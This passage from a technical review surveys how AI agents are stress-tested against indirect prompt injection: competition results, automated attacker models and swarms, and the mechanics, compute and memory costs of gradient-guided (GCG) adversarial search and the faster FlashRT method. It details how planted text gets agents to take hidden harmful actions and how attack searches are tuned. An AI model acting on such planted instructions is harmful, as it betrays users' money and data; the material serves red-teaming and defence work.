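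*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and larger competition that tested 13 models from several companies. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize fund was $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants could see the conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they did not know which model they were attacking.

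Dziemian and colleagues divided the number of successes by the number of attempts, which gave success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counted by scenario, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The results leave out four scenarios from a trial round.) The count by scenario is a better guide to whether a determined attacker can succeed, while the rate per attempt is a better guide to the chance that one text from a skilled attacker will work.

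In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that didn't reveal it. In seven others only the action counted, and in two only the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official attack success rate. An honest report afterwards is better than none, but the attack has still done harm if the user's money has gone to a stranger.

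For every model, the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. Success rates are harder to compare between models, because participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people contributed many of the successes. But Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and how many people had attacked it, so uneven effort is a less likely explanation for the large differences.

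Successful attacks from a competition can be reused as a cheap fixed test for other models, but how well they work depends on which model they first broke. The researchers reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models. The few that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Those that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester with a limited number of queries should start with attacks that broke a robust model.

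Such a collection loses its value as developers train newer models to resist attacks like those in it. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Less than 1% work on more recent Gemini models. By then, a low score on the human attacks has the same limits as a low score on any other fixed set of attacks.

### Attackers built from frontier models

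OpenAI used the competition's scenarios to compare its own models with people at attacking GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them, and GPT-Red, a version trained specifically for this work, did best. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

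OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play. It attacks a varied group of models, which are trained at the same time to resist it while still completing their tasks. As these models improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In early experiments with only one opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack, so OpenAI used several opponents. GPT-Red is allowed to change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, and gets no reward if it breaks this rule. It often sees the probabilities of the opponent's tokens, which customers may not get.

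OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, and none of the original human attacks worked. This is an improvement over earlier models, but it partly reflects testing against the same attacker used in training. OpenAI therefore also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire task types out of the training. GPT-5.6's resistance on those ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Outsiders would need a different attacker of similar strength to tell how much of the improvement carries over to other attackers.

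The most demanding published test by another company is Google DeepMind's. Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios from 249 imaginary tools in 53 areas, such as tutoring and thermostats. In each scenario, the user's task needs tools from one area, and the attacker wants the model to call one tool, once, from an unrelated area. The planted text goes into the last tool response before the model's next step. The attacker's goals are random and harmless, so a model can't pass just by recognising that an action would be dangerous.

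The attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can try up to 20 texts, for a total of up to 320 tries per scenario. Team members share notes, and all the agents can see the best texts found so far. The swarm starts with a set of approaches that worked against an older version of Gemini. A scenario counts as broken if any try makes the model call the tool the attack is aiming for, with the right details.

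The next table shows the percentage of scenarios that each model resisted. The columns differ in which model the attacking agents used and how many tries they had.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
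| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted 66% of the 100 scenarios (95% Wilson interval 56% to 75%). The last three models have open weights, and each resisted 1%.

A tester who used a Flash model as the attacker, with 150 tries, would have found no successful attack on Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 13 with the same number of tries. The number of tries also matters, since the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted fell from 31% to 6% when the attacker had the full number of tries.

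Kurakin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are better attackers. Most of their evidence is the large difference between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models. The Flash models differed little, and the study gives two figures, 11% and 17%, for what appears to be the same test of Gemini 3.8 Flash against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Small gaps between attackers in these results are therefore not worth interpreting.

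Two other choices made the attack stronger. When the Flash 3.8 attacker could read the defending model's reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%. Letting the swarm add its successes to the store as it moved through the scenarios made a much larger difference. Against the Argon attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 34% of scenarios when the store was fixed, but only 5% when it started empty and grew during the test. The main table's results used a fixed store, so even Gemini 4 Argon's 66% may overstate its resistance to an attacker who learns from earlier successes.

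In other ways the test is harsher than real life. Few real attackers would get feedback on 320 tries. The scenarios are synthetic, and a model might refuse a harmful request more often than these harmless ones. Google also switched off its safety classifiers and the other defences that run outside its Gemini models. The results measure how well the model itself resists planted instructions, not the risk to someone using a finished Google product.

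One small experiment left those defences on. The swarm, using GLM-5.3, attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo and broke 6, with 25 tries at each. The low number can't be credited to the defences alone, because the scenarios were different and the swarm had far fewer tries. An attack from Prompt Siren, a public testing toolkit, broke only 2 of the same 80.

Most developers keep their adaptive attackers private to prevent misuse, but a tester without access to GPT-Red or Google's swarm can still train one for a particular application. Yin and colleagues have published PISmith's code, and *AutoDojo* retrained both PISmith and RL-Hammer. Kurakin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call Prompt Siren's attack the only adaptive attacker that outsiders can reproduce. Testers should train an attacker for their application before treating the failure of a weak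 public attack as evidence of safety.

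## Gradient-guided search and where its time and memory go

Most white-box tests, in which the tester has the model's weights, use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG for jailbreaks, and testers of prompt injection and knowledge corruption now use it to choose the prefix and suffix around a payload. On a long document, one search can take an hour and need several large GPUs.

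### The loss

GCG looks for the adversarial text T with the lowest loss. In the notation used earlier, the loss is

L(T) = −Σ log Pr(Ŷ_i | I_s ‖ C_l ‖ T ‖ C_r ‖ I_u ‖ Ŷ_<i)

where Ŷ_i is the i-th token of the target output and Ŷ_<i is the part of the target before it. If the target has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 50% and 10%, the whole target has a probability of 5% and the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target.

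A low loss does not guarantee success. Suppose nine tokens of a target are nearly certain and the tenth has a probability of 30%. The loss is only 1.2, but a model that always picks the likeliest token will miss the target if another token has a probability of 40% at that step. Testers therefore still have to generate the answer and check it.

The choice of target also matters. A jailbreak search usually targets only the opening of a compliant answer, on the assumption that the model will then continue it. In a jailbreak test from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), GCG got two Qwen2.5 models to comply, but their answers were about unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

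*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks on agents succeeded more often when the search targeted a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to do the action than when it targeted the exact tool call the attacker wants. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 13% with the sentence and 5% with the tool call, probably because a tool call is long and one wrong character can break it.

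### One iteration

The search starts from a meaningless text, such as a row of x's, and repeats four steps.

1. The program runs the model on the whole input with the target attached and computes the loss. It then works back through the same calculation to get gradients, which is called the backward pass. For every position in the prefix and suffix, this gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The difference between two tokens' numbers estimates how the loss would change if one replaced the other.
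2. At each position, the program shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible replacements.
3. It picks 512 of these at random and makes a candidate text from each, changing one token. It runs the model on every candidate to get the exact loss. These runs are forward passes, which need no gradients.
4. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current text.

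Zou and colleagues used these settings in the GCG paper and ran 500 iterations, so a full search takes 500 backward passes and 256,000 forward passes on candidates. Their algorithm moves to the best of the 512 candidates even if that candidate is worse than the current text. The version Wang and colleagues describe keeps the current text until a candidate beats it, and needs a new gradient only then.

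Many testers run GCG through Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source program that by default runs 250 iterations with the same shortlist size and number of candidates. Optional improvements include replacing several tokens at once and storing earlier good texts.

The search chooses tokens, but the attacker must plant them as text, which the target system may split into different tokens. The attack may then stop working. By default, nanoGCG discards any candidate whose tokens change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. Hofer and colleagues do the same, and also allow only ordinary printable characters so that the text survives the file formats that tools use.

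### Why the gradient is not enough

Attacks on image classifiers need far fewer trials than attacks on language models, because a program can change every pixel slightly in the direction the gradient gives. Tokens are discrete, so every replacement is a large change, and the gradient is only reliable for small ones. A token that is estimated to reduce the loss substantially can increase it instead, so the program has to run the model to check.

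There are also too many possible texts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are 10^100 possible texts and 2 million ways to change one token. GCG tests 512 of those changes at each step.

In the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight chatbot, produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88% of them, AutoPrompt on 25%, and two older gradient methods, PEZ and GBDA, on none. AutoPrompt is almost the same as GCG, but it tests replacements at only one position per step, while GCG spreads the same number of trials over all positions. The choice of candidates therefore strongly affects the success rate, even when the number of forward passes is the same.

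### Forward passes take most of the time

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. But the original settings use one gradient for 512 candidates, so the forward passes on those candidates make up more than 99% of the computation.

A rough count of the operations in one forward pass on n tokens is

2Pn + 2Ldn²

where P is the number of weights, L is the number of layers and d is the combined width of a layer's attention heads. The first term is there because each token uses each weight once, in a multiplication and an addition. The second is for attention, the part of the model in which every token draws on all the tokens before it. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

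For this model, going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 makes the input 32 times as long, and the forward pass takes about 48 times as much compute. The attention term grows with the square of the length, but it doesn't overtake the linear term until about 61,000 tokens.

At 32,768 tokens, evaluating one candidate takes about 8 × 10^14 operations. A GPU that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need two seconds per candidate, or six days for all 256,000. Fifty documents would take it about 300 days. Wang and colleagues stopped each search at 10,000 candidates, or earlier if the loss fell low enough. The table shows nanoGCG's results on undefended Llama-3.1-8B under these limits, averaged over 50 cases.

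| Dataset | Words in context | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, nanoGCG | Peak memory | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 8,734 | 6% | 88% | 82.9 GB | 61 minutes |
| MuSiQue | 11,214 | 32% | 80% | 89.7 GB | 53 minutes |
| NarrativeQA | 18,409 | 60% | 88% | 164.8 GB | 46 minutes |

The longest documents took the least time. Each candidate takes longer to test in a longer document, but the number of candidates the search needs depends on how difficult the target is, and the fixed attack's results suggest that NarrativeQA's targets were the easiest. Search time also depends on the model. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a GCG variant called I-GCG needed an average of 26 iterations to jailbreak Qwen2.5-7B and 792 for Llama-2-7B, where it succeeded on fewer than half the requests. Because document length alone doesn't predict search time, a tester should run a few cases before promising a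 date.

At these rates, 50 cases from each of the three datasets take about 133 hours on a machine with four large GPUs. Using a much smaller model to filter out poor candidates first can shorten this. Gray Swan AI measured a speed-up of up to 2.9 times with this method.

### The backward pass takes most of the memory

During a forward pass, the software can discard most of a layer's intermediate results (activations) once the next layer has used them. A backward pass works from the last layer to the first and needs the activations again, so the software has to keep them for every layer and token. Wang and colleagues say that this often takes two to four times as much memory as a forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B with a context of 32K tokens, they measured peak memory use of 264.1 GB with nanoGCG.

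It is easy to assume that the key-value cache is to blame, since it is the usual memory problem when people run models on long inputs. For each token, every layer computes a set of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens use in attention. The cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128, and stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes

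2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

where the first 2 is for keys and values. For 32,768 tokens, that comes to 4 GiB, less than 2% of the 264.1 GB. The model's weights take another 16 GB, whatever the length of the input.

That leaves about 244 GB, most of which must be activations. Spread over 32,768 tokens, it is 7.4 MB per token, more than 50 times the size of the cache. This is plausible because a layer's final output for one token takes only 8 KiB, but the layer also computes many intermediate results, some of them 3.5 times as wide. The 7.4 MB is equivalent to about 28 final outputs per layer.

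Wang and colleagues also list attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every other token, among the things that fill the memory. Their software can't have kept these maps in full, because at this length they would take 69 GB for a single layer and 2.2 TB for all 32. Modern attention routines compute the maps in pieces and discard them, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the input's length rather than its square.

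Even so, 264.1 GB needs at least three of the 96 GB GPUs in that experiment. For Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights alone take 140 GB, nanoGCG did not fit even on all four GPUs, despite the shorter contexts of a question-answering test. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, *TAO-Attack* reports a peak of 33 GB for I-GCG, which fits on one GPU. Most GCG research uses such prompts, so its resource figures are a poor guide to what a test on long documents will need.

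Limited memory also slows the search. Evaluating candidates in batches is faster, but each extra candidate needs its own working memory, so Wang and colleagues had to evaluate theirs one at a time.

### Why a passage near the start costs most

The cache saves time in a search, but only for the text before the planted passage. A token's keys and values depend on that token and the ones before it. Changing a token in T therefore doesn't affect the keys and values for the developer's instruction I_s or the left part of the context C_l, so the program can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate. The program has to process the adversarial text, the right part of the context C_r, the user's input and the target output again for each candidate, because everything from T onwards may change.

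The table applies the earlier formula to Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 tokens. It leaves out the adversarial text, the user's input and the target because they are short.

| Where the planted text is | Tokens to process again | Operations per candidate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 32,768 | 100% |
| In the middle | 16,384 | 59% |
| 90% of the way through | 3,277 | 13% |

In the middle, the cost falls by less than half because the remaining tokens still have to attend to all the earlier ones.

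The position affects memory in the same way. If the program treats the cached part as fixed, the backward pass needs activations only from the planted text onwards, so a long right context means a large memory bill. (If the planted text was in the middle when Wang and colleagues measured the 264.1 GB, as in their other prompt injection tests, the activations took about twice the 7.4 MB for each token the backward pass covered.)

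A tester could avoid most of the computation by planting text only near the end of each document, but this would leave earlier positions untested, and position can change how well an attack works, especially when a defence is in place. In a RAG system, the tester may not be able to choose the position, because the retriever determines the order of the texts. *FlashRT*, proposed by Wang and colleagues, reduces the computation by recomputing only part of the right context.

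### Does it still find the strongest attacks?

Hofer and colleagues found that gradient-guided search produced weaker attacks on agents than methods that need less time and memory, which makes its heavy use of both harder to justify. They paired five user tasks with four attacker's goals in each of AgentDojo's four areas (office work, banking, travel and Slack messages), for a total of 80 pairs. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action.

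Their GCG attack put 15 optimised tokens before the payload and 15 after it, and ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step. They compared it with TAP, the black-box search in which one model writes attacks and another scores them. GPT-5 wrote the attacks, and each TAP search could try at most 120 texts, compared with 204,800 for GCG. The researchers ran every search four times and tested each resulting text six times.

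The table shows the results on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. A "universal" attack tunes one prefix and suffix on 18 training pairs and uses them for many tasks.

| Attack | ASR | Time per search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one task | 23.0% | 1.5 hours |
| TAP, one task | 44.6% | 0.6 hours |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 hours |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 hours |

TAP succeeded about twice as often as GCG in less than half the time, without using the model's weights. The 320 single-task GCG searches on one model add up to 480 GPU-hours, at 1.5 hours each.

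They also replaced the gradient's shortlist with random tokens and left the rest of GCG unchanged. On 40 of the pairs, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. With so few pairs, this doesn't show that random tokens are better, but it suggests that the gradient contributed little. If the same were true of long documents, testers could drop the backward pass and avoid most of the memory use. The experiment doesn't show whether it is, because it covered only short agent tasks and one 4-billion-parameter model.

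Hofer and colleagues ran the GCG search only on Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They tested the other models with texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B, without changing them. On a set of 20 pairs, the single-task texts had an ASR of 61.3% on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B, 24.4% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore can't count on a GCG text working on another company's model. The study doesn't show that GCG fails on larger and newer models, because it didn't test what a developer with GPT-5's weights would find by running GCG on it. TAP's 4.5% on GPT-5 isn't comparable with the GCG result, because TAP queried GPT-5 during the search.

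TAP's advantage also depended on a strong attacker model. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, universal TAP's success rate fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below universal GCG's. Single-task TAP's rate fell only to 36.6%.

On long documents, the comparison comes out differently. Wang and colleagues ran both methods on Meta-SecAlign-8B, with GPT-4o-mini writing TAP's attacks. On MuSiQue, nanoGCG succeeded in 86% of cases and TAP in 82%, and on NarrativeQA the figures were 86% and 80%. With 50 cases, these are practically ties, and TAP was 13 times faster. On GovReport, nanoGCG succeeded every time and TAP only 38% of the time. (Yin and colleagues measured an average of 11% for TAP on this model with other goals, so its results vary a lot with the set-up.)

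The kind of target probably explains much of the disagreement. In the document tests, the model had to produce a prepared answer word for word, and GovReport's answers were the longest. The loss measures how likely the model is to produce that exact answer, so it can guide the choice of each token. A model that writes persuasive text has no comparable guide. An agent has to make the right tool call, and optimizing for an agreeable sentence only approximates that goal. Wang and colleagues' own agent test supports this explanation, because it counted an attack on a medical-records agent as successful when the agent wrote that it needed to delete the database. nanoGCG succeeded 76% of the time.

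Evidence on whether larger models are harder to attack is mixed and comes mostly from other kinds of attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG jailbreaks succeed less often on larger models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which used the older Pythia models, found that extra computation helped the attacker less on larger models in four tasks, while size made almost no difference in two others. Size alone does not protect a model from long-context attacks. The more efficient search in *FlashRT* succeeded on 90% of questions with Llama-3.1-70B, a model too large for nanoGCG to attack.

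A poor result can also come from a poorly tuned search. *Claudini* (2026) tuned GCG's settings automatically and lowered its average loss across five tests from 4.43 to 3.26. Wang and colleagues found a larger difference when they attacked DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained to reason before it answers. Plain nanoGCG succeeded on 4% of the questions. They then let the program restart a failed search up to five times and adjust how many tokens it replaced at once. These changes raised the success rate to 86% and the average time from 92 to 127 minutes.

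## Cutting the cost with partial recomputation and partial gradients

In gradient-guided search, forward passes that test candidate texts take most of the time, and the backward pass takes most of the memory. *FlashRT*, which Wang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University published in April 2026, reduces both by approximating. It recomputes only part of the text after the planted passage when testing a candidate, and it computes gradients on a random fifth of the document. In the main experiments, FlashRT succeeded as often as the best exact search, in roughly a quarter to a half of the time and with a third to a half of the memory.

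### Reusing cache entries that are slightly out of date

A candidate usually differs from the current best text by only one or a few tokens. But changing even one token alters the cache entries for the whole right context C_r, and an exact search must recompute all of them. FlashRT does not recompute most of them, on the assumption that few of the changes affect the answer.

Each time the search adopts a new best text, the program runs the model on the complete input and stores the keys and values for every token. To test the next candidate, it recomputes them for the adversarial text T, the user's input I_u, the target output Ŷ and a fraction β of C_r. For the rest of C_r, it reuses the stored entries, which were computed with the current best text rather than the candidate. The stored entries for everything before T are still exact.

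In each layer, the program replaces the old keys and values of the recomputed tokens, and those tokens then attend to all the entries, both new and stored. The resulting loss includes the candidate's direct effect on the target output and its indirect effect through the recomputed part of C_r, but not its indirect effect through the rest. The loss is exact when β = 1.

To choose which part of C_r to recompute, FlashRT measures how strongly the target output attends to it. The attention weight α(x_i, x_j) is the share of token x_j's attention that goes to an earlier token x_i. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute these weights separately. The program cuts C_r into segments of 50 tokens and gives each segment S an influence score, the average attention weight from the target's tokens to the segment's tokens:

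(1 / (|H| · |S| · |Ŷ|)) Σ_h Σ_i Σ_j α_h(x_i, x_j)

where h runs over a set of heads H, i over the tokens in S and j over the tokens in Ŷ. H contains only heads from the middle layers, 15 to 19 in a model with 32, because earlier research found that attention follows grammatical links between words most closely there. The program recomputes the segments with the highest scores until it has covered the fraction β. If C_r has 16,384 tokens and β is 0.2, that means about 66 of 328 segments.

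The program computes the scores from the current best text, so they could be wrong for a candidate. Wang and colleagues checked this on MuSiQue with Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 20% of tokens with the highest attention weights, 96.2% stayed in the top 20% after a small change to the planted text, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the program can wait for a new best text before updating the scores. However, this result doesn't measure the error in the loss, and changing several tokens at once could change the ranking more.

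Developers were already using partial recomputation to answer ordinary questions faster. *CacheBlend* (2024) stores a separate cache for each text in a RAG collection, joins the caches of the retrieved texts, and recomputes the tokens whose entries have changed most so that the texts can affect one another. The computation is proportional to the share of tokens selected. In the version *Request Order Matters* (2026) describes, the software compares each token's current key with its stored key at one layer, then selects the tokens with the largest squared differences and recomputes them at every later layer.

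FlashRT instead picks the tokens that matter most to one particular answer. The size of the change in an entry doesn't reliably show how much that entry affects the answer. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) reports that the tokens CacheBlend selects are often not the ones that attention focuses on, and that in some cases the answers remain clearly worse than with full recomputation. Errors matter less in a search than in an answer shown to a user, because the search program only needs to rank candidates and can check the best one with a full run.

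### One candidate at the midpoint

Suppose an attacker plants a text in the middle of a 32,768-token context and the tester sets β to 0.2. With an ordinary cache, the program must process the 16,384 tokens after the planted text for every candidate. FlashRT processes a fifth of those tokens, or about a tenth of the context. The figures in the table come from the earlier formula for Llama-3.1-8B, assuming the chosen segments are spread evenly, and exclude the short parts of the input.

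| Method | Context tokens processed per candidate | Operations, compared with no cache |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 32,768 | 100% |
| Exact search with a cache | 16,384 | 59% |
| FlashRT, β = 0.2 | 3,277 | 12% |

FlashRT therefore needs about a fifth as many operations as an exact search with a cache. The ratio is the same when a text is planted at the start, although both methods then process twice as many tokens.

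Near the end of the context the advantage disappears. If F is the number of tokens that the program always recomputes (the planted text, the question and the target) and R is the number in the right context, the number of tokens to process falls by a factor of

(F + R) / (F + βR)

With F = 150, the factor falls from 4.8 at R = 16,384 to 3.3 at R = 1,000 and 1.5 at R = 100. Wang and colleagues likewise found that FlashRT helped more when the planted text was near the beginning or middle.

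### A random fifth of the document for the gradient

To compute the gradient, FlashRT cuts the left and right contexts into 50-token segments and keeps a random fraction γ of them. It runs a forward and a backward pass on this shortened input, which still contains the whole planted text, the instruction, the question and the target. With γ = 0.2, a context of 32,768 tokens shrinks to about 6,550, leaving far fewer activations to store.

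A random selection may leave out the passages that compete most with the attack. If 100 candidates in a row fail to lower the loss, the program draws new segments and computes a new gradient. Testing one candidate took an average of 0.157 seconds on MuSiQue, so a poor selection wastes about 16 seconds before the program replaces it.

An error in the gradient does less harm than an error in the loss. The search uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try, so a bad gradient wastes some time on candidates that fail their tests. It uses the loss to choose which text to keep. Suppose the current best text has a loss of 2.0, and a candidate with a true loss of 2.3 is estimated at 1.9. FlashRT's published algorithm keeps the worse text, because it computes the exact loss only after the replacement and doesn't reverse it. If a candidate with a true loss of 1.8 is estimated at 2.1, the search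 discards an improvement.

Even a gradient from the full context is only a rough guide. On short agent tasks, Hofer and colleagues found that shortlists chosen at random did about as well as those chosen by gradient, which suggests that a search can still work with a poor gradient.

### Time, memory and success in the main tests

Wang and colleagues ran the first 50 cases from each of six datasets on Llama-3.1-8B, using a machine with four 96 GB H100 GPUs. For the three prompt injection datasets, they put the injected text in the middle of a long document. For the three knowledge corruption datasets, they put a false passage from *PoisonedRAG* before 100 retrieved texts. Each search tuned 30 tokens before the payload and 30 after it, and tested up to 10,000 candidates one at a time.

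They compared FlashRT with nanoGCG and nanoGCG-OPT, the version that restarts failed searches and adjusts how many tokens it replaces at once. They also tried a much simpler shortcut, context clipping, which runs the entire search on a random 20% of the document's sentences. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), the average minutes per case and the average peak memory in GB.

| Dataset | Context clipping | nanoGCG | nanoGCG-OPT | FlashRT |
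|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 54% / 4 / 41 | 80% / 53 / 90 | 94% / 70 / 92 | 94% / 16 / 42 |
| NarrativeQA | 64% / 8 / 61 | 88% / 46 / 165 | 98% / 45 / 169 | 98% / 17 / 54 |
| GovReport | 62% / 8 / 35 | 88% / 61 / 83 | 100% / 19 / 88 | 100% / 9 / 36 |
| Natural Questions | 66% / 7 / 32 | 88% / 29 / 84 | 100% / 23 / 86 | 100% / 8 / 30 |
| HotpotQA | 78% / 4 / 33 | 82% / 30 / 91 | 100% / 21 / 91 | 100% / 8 / 30 |
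| MS-MARCO | 72% / 6 / 27 | 84% / 37 / 65 | 100% / 15 / 67 | 100% / 6 / 26 |

FlashRT was 2.6 to 7 times as fast as plain nanoGCG, which the abstract rounds to "2×-7×". The abstract's example of a search that fell from an hour to under ten minutes comes from GovReport, where restarts and the adjustable number of replacements alone cut the time from 61 minutes to 19. nanoGCG-OPT is the fairer comparison because it restarts failed searches, as FlashRT does. FlashRT was 2.2 to 4.4 times as fast as nanoGCG-OPT.

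The same applies to the success rates. The paper reports that FlashRT raised the attack success rate on NarrativeQA from 88% to 98%, but nanoGCG-OPT also reached 98% with exact losses and full gradients. The approximations save time and memory, but these results don't suggest that they find attacks an exact search would miss.

FlashRT takes about a quarter as long as nanoGCG to run a whole test. Fifty cases from each of the three prompt injection datasets take 133 hours with nanoGCG, 112 with nanoGCG-OPT and 35 with FlashRT. The three knowledge corruption datasets take 79, 49 and 18 hours, respectively.

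Wang and colleagues compare FlashRT with nanoGCG-OPT in 19 settings, including other models and defences, and the ASRs are identical in 18 of them. In ten of the 18, both programs failed on some cases. These matches are surprising because two searches that pick candidates at random would normally differ by a case or two out of 50, even if they were equally good. One possible explanation is that any search of this kind would fail on the same few cases. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the matches or report repeated runs, which would show how much the results vary by chance.

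Memory use fell by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 compared with either version of nanoGCG. Excluding the model's 16 GB of weights, the knowledge corruption tests used about a fifth as much memory as nanoGCG-OPT, as expected when computing gradients on a fifth of the context. In the longest test, with 32K tokens, peak memory fell by a factor of four, from 264.1 GB to 65.7 GB, because the weights were a smaller part of the total.

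One 96 GB GPU could therefore hold a typical search on any of the six datasets, while nanoGCG needed two for NarrativeQA. The memory figures are averages of each case's peak, so testers should leave spare memory for the longest documents.

Gradient checkpointing, a standard technique in training models, also saves memory, though Wang and colleagues don't compare it with their method. It keeps only a few activations from the forward pass and recomputes the others during the backward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 tokens, keeping just each layer's final output would take 8 GiB, plus working space for one layer at a time. The gradient would be exact. Each gradient would require roughly one extra forward pass, but a search needs few gradients compared with candidate tests. Checkpointing could quite possibly achieve much of FlashRT's memory saving without any approximation, but it wouldn't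 reduce the time spent testing candidates.

### Why clipping the context fails

Context clipping was about as fast as FlashRT or faster, but it succeeded in only 54% to 78% of cases. It still beat the fixed attacks on every dataset, by 56 percentage points on GovReport and by 4 on NarrativeQA. A tester who relied on clipping for MuSiQue would report that the attack works about half the time, even though a better search succeeds in 47 of 50 cases.

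The search solves an easier task than the real one. It looks for a text that produces the target output among a fifth of the sentences, but the text has to work among all of them. The missing sentences may contain the correct answer or draw attention away from the planted text. Restarting the search up to five times with different sentences did not fix this.

FlashRT also discards most of the document when it computes gradients, but it tests each candidate with the whole document in the cache. Four-fifths of the later cache entries are slightly out of date, yet they still compete for the target output's attention. The comparison with clipping supports the view that the loss must be computed more accurately than the gradient, but it isn't a clean test because the methods differ in other ways. For example, clipping keeps the same sentences for a whole search, while FlashRT draws new segments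 as it goes.

### Why the search isn't five times as fast

On Natural Questions, nanoGCG-OPT took 1,387 seconds per case and FlashRT took 489. A fivefold saving would have reduced the time to 277 seconds. Calculating influence scores accounts for 40 seconds of the difference.

Another part of the computation comes after each improvement, when the program has to run the model on the complete input to refill the cache and then compute a new gradient. In the midpoint example, the complete run takes at least as much computation as five approximate tests. This work adds up early in a search, because improvements tend to be frequent while the planted text is still close to random.

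The approximation also makes the search need more forward and backward passes. When Wang and colleagues increased β, each test took more time, but the search reached its goal in fewer passes because the estimated losses were more accurate. Halving the time per test therefore doesn't halve the total time.

Finally, GPUs are less efficient at partial recomputation because they work best on large, regular blocks of tokens, while partial recomputation handles fewer tokens from scattered places. The program also needs a mask, a table that stops each recomputed token from attending to later tokens. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026), a study of faster question answering, found that partial recomputation lost some of its advantage when full recomputation could use a faster attention routine without such a mask. It concludes that developers need faster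 routines for selected tokens.

Published speed-ups depend on which of these steps are timed. *RelaxKV* (2026), another method for ordinary question answering, counts the time for scoring and selecting tokens, collecting their cache entries, recomputing them and updating the cache, but not the time to build the reusable cache. That measure suits a company that builds a cache once and uses it for many customers. A search has to keep rebuilding its cache, so Wang and colleagues' total time per case is more useful to a tester.

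Switching to vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly, didn't help. The average test on MuSiQue took 0.186 seconds instead of 0.157, and the search needed an extra GPU. vLLM's main strength is generating long answers for many users at once, but a search only needs the probability of one fixed answer.

Almost all the time saved comes from forward passes that need less computation. When *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) estimated the computation that different attacks need, varying the amount assumed for GCG's backward pass changed the total by only about 1% for large models.

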